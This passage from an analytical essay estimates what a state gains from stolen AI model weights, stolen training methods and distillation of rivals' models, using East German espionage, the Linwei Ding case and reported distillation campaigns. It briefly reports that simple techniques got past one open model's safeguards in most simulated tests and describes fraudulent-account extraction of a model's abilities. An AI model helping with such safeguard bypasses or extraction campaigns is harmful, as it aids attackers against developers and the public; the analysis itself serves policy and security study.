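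Secrecy removes other ways of learning. The trained steel plants ran courses for engineers from related factories, and productivity at plants linked to them rose 19 percent more than at plants linked to those that had received only machines. A factory that must hide where its technology came from can't easily teach its suppliers. It may also be unable to ask the manufacturer about a fault, or to sell the product in countries where the technology's owner could sue.

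Stolen material may be incomplete too, because spies take what they can reach. The steel plants and joint ventures were supposed to receive everything they needed to make a product, though they didn't always get it.

However, a thief can do better in two respects. Patents leave out details that the owner wants to keep secret, and a spy looks for those details. A stolen laboratory notebook with BASF's catalyst recipe might have saved American firms years of work on the Haber-Bosch process. The owner can also hold back its newest technology from a legal transfer, but a thief can target it directly.

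Theft and legal transfer can also work together. An engineer who has spent five years in a joint venture may be able to use stolen drawings that would have baffled the workers at Tangshan. The lack of teachers would matter less because the engineer had already learned from others. That could make theft more valuable to China today than the evidence from the steel plants suggests, but none of these studies measures the effect.

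## Would stolen model weights bring similar returns?

The steelworkers at Tangshan had Soviet machines but nobody to teach them how to use the equipment. A government that steals a finished AI model has less of this problem, because the model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers its developer set in training. Anyone who runs the same weights on enough suitable chips has the same working model. The Stasi, by contrast, mostly got documents and samples from which a factory still had to make a product.

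### A product that runs without its makers

A model's developers need a great deal of tacit knowledge to choose the data and rescue failing training runs. A thief can run the finished model without any of that knowledge, and so avoids failed trial batches like Du Pont's green indigo. The thief would still need it to build the next model.

The file is also easy to carry. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters, or individual weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they take up 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, the user has to load the weights into the memory of AI chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, one copy needs at least 16 chips, plus some more for the text it is working on. An intelligence service could afford many times that number.

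Weights are lists of numbers, so to run the model a thief also has to know the order in which its calculations use them, and needs software that spreads those calculations over many chips. Free software for running large models would help, but engineers might have to adapt it to an unpublished design or to another make of chip. The ability to do this work is a form of absorptive capacity, and China has plenty, because its companies already run their own very large models.

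Serving a model to millions of people is much harder. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot had the weights, the software and the staff, but not enough chips. It planned to publish the weights, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips, but a thief who wants to keep the theft secret can't publish them.

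China as a whole is short of chips compared with the United States. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. A stolen model would have to run on chips that China already uses for other models, so it could raise productivity across the economy only to the extent that it did the same work better than those models.

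Some uses of stolen weights need very little computing power. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A chip shortage would therefore limit the economic benefits of stolen weights far more than their value to a spy agency. Productivity statistics would leave out most of that intelligence value, as they left out the military value of what the Stasi collected.

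### How many months a theft buys

A stolen model gives an advantage only until the thief has something equally good. Suppose the thief's own programme will match the model G months after the theft, and the thief needs d months to get the stolen copy running. The theft then buys

G − d

months' use of a model the thief would have matched anyway. If d is larger than G, the theft buys nothing.

A reasonable stand-in for G is how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a country with no AI programme could use them too. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. That lag grows by a day every day until someone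 releases a better open model, but the formula needs the lag on the day the weights came out. This was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model. Three months is a fair round number for all of them.

The gap in cybersecurity is wider. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

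These gaps depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the three-month estimate may be too low.

Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and a thief inside the company could take one. The table adds three months to the gap to account for these models. The three months are a guess, and Chinese developers' own unreleased models would offset part of them. For example, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days before releasing the weights.

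| What the thief takes | G (months) | Use gained if d = 1 | Use gained if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, general use | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Released model, hacking | 6.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Unreleased model, general use | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Unreleased model, hacking | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

For general use, stealing a released model gains the thief at most two months, and slow deployment cancels that gain. Even two months may be too high, because the thief could perhaps have bought access to the same model through a middleman. Having the weights would still allow the thief to work in private, retrain the model and remove its safeguards. For hackers, GLM-5.3 already offers much of this for free. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests.

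The advantage also shrinks during the months of use. With the unreleased model for general use (G = 6, d = 1), the thief's own best model is five months of progress behind the stolen one on the day the thief starts using it. Five months later the two are level. The advantage averages 2.5 months of progress over those five months, for a total of 2.5 × 5 = 12.5. In general the total is (G − d)² / 2, so doubling the months of use quadruples the total.

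Suppose that a spy stays inside the company for two years and copies every new model as soon as it is finished. After the first month, the thief always has a model five months better than its own. The total is 23 × 5, or 115, about nine times as much as from a single theft. With a gap of three months, continuous access is worth 46, which is 23 times the 2 from a single theft. A company that quickly discovers a break-in and cuts off the spy's access may therefore prevent most of the damage, even though it can't get the first file back.

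A thief with continuous access is still a month behind the leader and loses the advantage soon after losing access. The steady inflow in the East German persistence calculation works similarly.

### Which East German findings carry over

The East German coefficients cannot be used to estimate the returns from stolen weights, because a complete model has little in common with the average stolen item. The patterns in the East German results are a better guide, though some suggest higher returns for weights and others suggest lower ones.

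Value should be even more concentrated in a few items. A thief gains almost nothing from a model that is worse than the best free one. On Raschka's scores, Claude Fable 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic in June 2026, was behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. A thief can also see from published benchmarks which released models are worth stealing. The Stasi took about four months to grade an item, and in that time an open-weight model might catch up with a stolen one.

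Industrial espionage had a larger effect per item in industries near the frontier, but this pattern should be weaker for stolen model weights, and could reverse. Running a finished model takes much less absorptive capacity than making a chip from drawings, and a country further behind has more to gain because it would take longer to match the model by itself. Open-weight models limit that extra gain, because even a country with no AI programme can download a model about three months behind the frontier. Among countries with enough chips and engineers, distance from the frontier may therefore hardly matter.

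The gains from stolen weights should fade much faster than those from industrial espionage. East German industry's gains halved every three years at the fast end of the range, whereas the advantage from a stolen model may disappear within months. But the effects of using the model can outlast that advantage. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues say that comparable models became available to everyone about five months after the announcement. A government that had stolen the weights in the first week could have used them to look for vulnerabilities in the same software, and kept its access to any computers it broke into long after the model was out of date.

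The East German result gives no usable prediction about whether stolen weights would crowd out the thief's own research, because it comes from a steady supply of secrets. A single theft that is useful for a few months is unlikely to make a government cancel a research programme, but continuous access might slow one down or end it. If two years of access slowed the thief's own programme by a quarter, a six-month gap would have grown to twelve months by the time the access ended.

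There is some indirect evidence that this need not happen. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek can all download one another's weights, yet all three still train their own models. But they compete for customers, and a state laboratory with a secret supply of American models might behave more like an East German factory.

### When the stolen model does research

A stolen model can also help to build its successor, unlike a stolen dye or turbine. If it speeds up the thief's own research, part of the gain survives after the model is obsolete. The calculation so far leaves out this lasting gain, because it assumes that people use a model only until a better one comes along.

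The most relevant figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude had led.

The 26 percent is a share of work, not a gain in speed. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because experiments still have to wait for chips.

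The evaluation group METR tried to measure the speed directly. It tentatively estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

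Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and those chips deserve part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × chips^0.45

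Labour here includes work by AI, and "chips" means the computing power available for research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Taken at face value, a fourfold gain would make progress 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast with the same chips.

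A thief would gain much less than that, because it already has AI models that help with its research. Suppose its own models triple its researchers' output, and the stolen model would quadruple it. Progress would then be (4/3)^0.55, or 1.17, times as fast. Using the stolen model for two months would add at most ten days of progress, and using it for five months would add at most 26 days. The actual gain would be smaller, because the thief's own models would be improving at the same time.

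Running the stolen model may also use up chips that the thief needs for experiments. If it took a quarter of them, progress would be only 1.03 times as fast (1.17 × 0.75^0.45). The formula may also overstate the gain for a thief that is short of chips, since it assumes that more labour always helps by the same proportion. A laboratory that already has more ideas than it can test gains little from a model that produces more. Anthropic writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast.

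The best counterargument is that a good model can find ways to do more with scarce chips. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on a problem in AI safety for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing power. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, compared with the 23 percent that two human researchers had closed in about a week. A thief with few chips could run a great deal of research like that. But code for large training runs has probably had far more human attention than a small test program, so there is less left to speed up, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

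AI-assisted research could also make a theft more valuable by increasing the lead. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower's does not, the follower needs six months to match three months of the leader's progress. A theft with a one-month delay would then save the follower five months instead of two. Public models show no sign of this yet, since the lags of the Chinese models in Raschka's data fell from 130 days to 95 and then 64. The lead may be growing among unreleased models, which outsiders can't see.

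### Forecasts of weight theft

The best-known forecast that includes a theft of weights is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of a model that has tripled the pace at which its American developer improves its algorithms.

Some of these assumptions look reasonable so far. Epoch AI estimates China's share of chips at about 10 percent, and Mowshowitz reads METR's report as putting actual progress several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But neither is evidence about what a thief would gain. The tripling is what the developer gains on its own chips compared with having no AI help, whereas the thief would gain the difference between the stolen model and its own, on the chips it has.

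Forecasters also disagree about how much AI progress would speed up if research labour became faster. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the post from which Tadepalli took the formula, Greenblatt guesses that progress would double if labour became about five times as fast. The AI Futures Project's model seems to require labour to be about eight times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the boost it was observing, which Greenblatt takes to mean labour about 40 times as fast and considers far too high. If Anthropic was right, a stolen model's help with research would hardly matter. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has already doubled makes it less likely that Anthropic was right.

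The simple lead-time calculation treats all months alike, so it would fail if AI's acceleration of AI research compounded. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. A two-month lead could then be decisive, and the calculation would badly understate the value of a theft.

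However, the thief would start from the same model with fewer chips. If it had a seventh of the leader's chips and equal labour, it would progress at about 42 percent of the leader's pace, according to Greenblatt's formula. Even if it drew level on the day of the theft, it would be three months behind again after about five months. Chinese developers have kept up much better than this, perhaps because followers learn from the leaders in ways the formula leaves out. The calculation is therefore better evidence that a thief would fall behind after one theft than of how quickly it would do so.

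Even if officials confirmed that a state had stolen a leading model, researchers would still not know the return. The developer would keep its own copy, and its accounts might not change. If the state sold access to the model, researchers could look for a sudden improvement in the state's products and perhaps recognize the original model from its answers. If the state used the model only for hacking or secret research, they would have no product to examine and no date from which to measure the return.

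## Would stolen training methods bring similar returns?

A stolen model goes out of date within months, but a laboratory that stole the methods behind it could use them to train later models. Stolen methods also resemble what the Stasi collected more than stolen weights do, because the recipient still has to turn them into a product.

Nobody seems to have measured what a laboratory gains from stolen training methods. Researchers have measured how much published methods improve models and, to a lesser extent, what a model learns when it is trained on another model's answers. Most other claims about the returns rely on analogies with older industries.

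### What there is to steal

Some training methods are much easier to copy than others:

| Part | How much fits in documents or files | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic ideas | Nearly everything, sometimes in one sentence | Enough chips to benefit |
| Code and configurations | Nearly everything | Similar models and hardware, or engineers who can adapt the code |
| Data and training environments | Everything, though the files are large | Chips to train on them |
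| Chip and cluster designs | Most of the design | A factory able to make the chips, and software to run them |
| Judgement of experienced teams | Very little | The people themselves, or years of practice |

One of the most valuable ideas of recent years is that developers with more computing power should increase model size and training data at the same rate. Earlier researchers had recommended adding less data, partly because they had experimented on models that were too small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the correction made training about 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. Its discoverers published it in 2022, so a spy could have gained only a head start.

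The settings of a training run, such as how much data the model processes at each step, can matter as much as the training method itself. SGD, an older procedure for adjusting a model's weights, long seemed much worse than its successor, Adam. Later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues found only a very small difference when the right settings were used. A stolen settings file could therefore save a laboratory a long search for good settings.

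But the settings may not suit the thief's system. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives several reasons why an innovation might not spread beyond the company that made it. The company may keep the method secret or own the data it requires, or the method may work only with that company's combination of models, hardware and supporting software. A thief can steal both the method and the data, but still has to adapt the method to its own system.

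Training data needs less adaptation. Its value varies, but perhaps less than its reputation suggests. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. Training environments, which are sets of tasks that a model practises on with automatic feedback, may be worth more to a thief because they take a lot of skilled work to build.

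The argument that experienced teams matter rests mostly on an analogy with older industries, such as the Chinese steel plants that had Soviet teachers. A log of failed experiments would give a thief some of a team's judgement, but it would not help much with a problem the team had never faced.

### Why a thief with fewer chips gains less

Ho and colleagues estimated earlier that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A thief who could get even a small part of that gain from stolen files would benefit greatly. But a study by Gundlach and colleagues of where the gain came from suggests that much of it was available only to developers with a lot of computing power.

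They first removed individual improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements had less than doubled efficiency. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their individual gains. A thief that adds several stolen improvements to its own should therefore expect a smaller gain than multiplying their reported benefits would suggest.

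They then tested whether the gains depend on the size of the training run. They define the gain as a function f(C), such that a run with the new method needs only

C / f(C)

units of computing to match a run of C units with the old one. If f(C) is the same at every scale, small and large laboratories benefit in the same proportion. This was roughly true of most improvements. It was not true of the biggest one, the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing.

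The total gain from 2012 to 2023 may have been only about 20-fold for a tiny training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations. It was about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was typical for a notable model in 2023. The Transformer and the correction on data account for 88 percent of the larger gain on a logarithmic scale.

No serious rival is a million times smaller than the leader, so the contrast between 20 and 3,360 exaggerates the disadvantage of a laboratory in China. A rough interpolation between the two figures implies that the gain grows with computing to the power of 0.36. For a rival whose training runs are a seventh as large, this gives

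(1/7)^0.36 ≈ 0.5

so the rival would get a gain of about 1,700 from the same methods. That is still enormous, but the leader's sevenfold advantage in computing becomes roughly a fourteenfold advantage once both use the better methods.

These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters to the scale of 2023 models, so a small error in the measured trend would change them a lot. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, which may exaggerate the Transformer's advantage. The study covers methods up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, and they may not depend on scale in the same way.

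*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a better algorithm is useless without enough computing to match it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. Suppose a laboratory has A = 10 and T = 10, so its capability is 100. If it steals algorithms with A = 70, its capability is still 100. But if it then doubles its computing to 20, its capability rises to 400, compared with 200 without the theft. In this model, chips and stolen methods are worth more together than apart, and restrictions on chip sales also reduce the return to espionage.

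The same paper offers another explanation for the dependence on scale. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them as they expanded their computing. If so, a laboratory short of chips might do better to look for methods that work well with less computing than to copy the leader's.

Scale dependence could also make theft more valuable in one respect. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, an idea that is excellent at large scale may look mediocre or even do harm in a small test. A laboratory that can run only small tests might reject it. If the laboratory stole a report of what worked in the leader's largest runs, it would know which ideas to save its chips for. Such a report might be worth more than the code. This follows from the results, but nobody has tested it on a real laboratory.

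### The Google engineer's files

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how little a thief can gain from many technical documents. Prosecutors said that Ding took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, between spring 2022 and spring 2023 (Courthouse News, *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). He copied their contents into a notes app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

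The trial concerned 105 documents on how Google designs, builds and connects specialized AI chips. Ding had told potential investors in China that his start-up could build a supercomputer replicating Google's technology. He said in an application for a Chinese talent plan that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

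The prosecution and defence disagreed about what the files were worth. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that the prosecution's experts thought the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google over ten years. The defence said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. It added that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, and that patents had already made some of the information public.

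In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions, so the best-known prosecution over stolen AI secrets is no longer legally a case of state espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese state. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

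The judge had also found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting the start-up running. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the defence quoted this finding when it asked for home confinement, and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that the sentence was one day less than a year in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine.

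On this evidence, Ding gained about nothing from the theft, but his result is a poor guide to the documents' value. A company with hundreds of chip designers and access to a suitable factory might have used them to save years. The prosecution's experts claimed the documents could have saved Ding years too, but that was their opinion, and nobody has tested it.

The case would also be awkward to include in a statistical study. If Ding himself was the intended recipient, the theft would count as successful under Kao and Tadepalli's definition, even though it benefited nobody.

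### Training on a rival's answers

A company can also copy part of a rival's work without breaking into its offices or computers, by training a model on the outputs of the rival's model. This technique is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists unauthorized distillation and industrial espionage as separate ways to catch up. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to develop competing models.

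In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, an American technology policy group.

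| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

These are the accuser's own counts, and outsiders cannot check them. On 30 September, OpenAI similarly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

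None of the accused companies appears to have published a detailed reply, but the Chinese government has responded on their behalf. After several US agencies issued an advisory in September, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused the US of a double standard. Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

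Distillation mostly replaces the work of making data and training environments. Anthropic alleges that the companies collected Claude's answers to train on, had Claude grade their own models' answers, and generated practice tasks for reinforcement learning. None of this reveals Anthropic's code, its chip clusters or the reasons behind its choices.

### How much distillation improves a model

American officials and Chinese developers, who both have an interest in the answer, disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

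Benchmark scores can't settle the matter, as SCSP acknowledges, because they don't show where an improvement came from. By SCSP's approximate figures, Chinese models' lag behind American ones on an index of more than 50 benchmarks shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Distillation was spreading in Chinese industry while the lag grew. That fits poorly with the idea that distillation explains most of the catching-up, though American companies may simply have sped up even more.

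Controlled experiments are more informative but much smaller. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained by distillation with models trained by reinforcement learning on the same data. Reinforcement learning did more to raise the share of questions that a model answered correctly on its first attempt, while distillation did more to raise the share that it answered correctly at least once in several attempts. Distillation also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point, but the evidence for that combination comes only from models with at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

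Training a model on more of another model's outputs does not always help. In experiments published in 2024, a model with 13 billion parameters hardly improved on three standard tests when researchers gave it six times as much of this data. It learned mainly to copy the other model's style. Distillation now collects worked solutions to hard problems rather than ordinary chat, so this result probably understates what it can do.

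Practitioners' views fit the newer experiment. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the real leaps in ability. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster in a particular area, but calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed".

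Anthropic's logs may provide better evidence. They resemble the Stasi's list of deliveries, recording a date, a suspected recipient and the skills involved. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Researchers could test whether MiniMax's next model improved more in the targeted skills than in others, much as Bai and colleagues tested whether Chinese carmakers shared the strengths of their foreign partners' cars.

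The test would share a weakness of the East German study, because a company that wants a better coding model will probably do its own work on coding while it collects a rival's answers.

### Whether copying would displace research

In East Germany, industries that received more stolen material later applied for fewer patents. Nobody has measured whether AI laboratories that copy do less research of their own, so the arguments on both sides are partly analogies.

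The strongest reason to expect displacement is that the supply is continuous. A laboratory that can query each new American model has less reason to pay for the slow work of creating its own data. Beren suspects that Chinese laboratories could hire domestic experts to write good training data but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a model on about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

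The loss might not show up until a laboratory tried to take the lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for laboratories with few chips to compete: developing better algorithms and data themselves, replicating the leaders' innovations, and training on the leaders' outputs. The last two mainly help a laboratory catch up, so only the first offers a chance of overtaking the leaders.

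But copying can also make a laboratory's own research more productive. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that distillation saves development effort and gives a company a better starting point for its next models. The experiment in which distillation improved later reinforcement learning supports this, although it measured model performance rather than how much research a laboratory does. A laboratory that gets its practice tasks cheaply can also put more staff and money into algorithms.

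Stolen methods may displace even less of the thief's own research when they come from experiments it could never have run. A laboratory that lacks the chips to test an idea at full scale has no test to cancel when it learns the result. Theft is more likely to displace research the laboratory can run, such as work on getting more out of fewer chips, because managers may prefer to imitate a leading laboratory with very different resources.

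The supply is also less reliable than the Stasi's was. An American company can close accounts or change what its models reveal. This risk gives Chinese laboratories a reason to maintain their own research, and competition among them gives them another.

Dependence on distillation probably varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs distil because they lack data, and that China's large technology companies have much less need to distil. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, one of the largest, of distillation. If true, this weakens the argument, though Alibaba could use distillation without depending on it.

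Copying would most likely displace some work on data but leave most research on algorithms in place. This judgement is based on the incentives of companies that compete for customers. As with stolen weights, the East German result is a more relevant warning for a secret state laboratory than for such companies.
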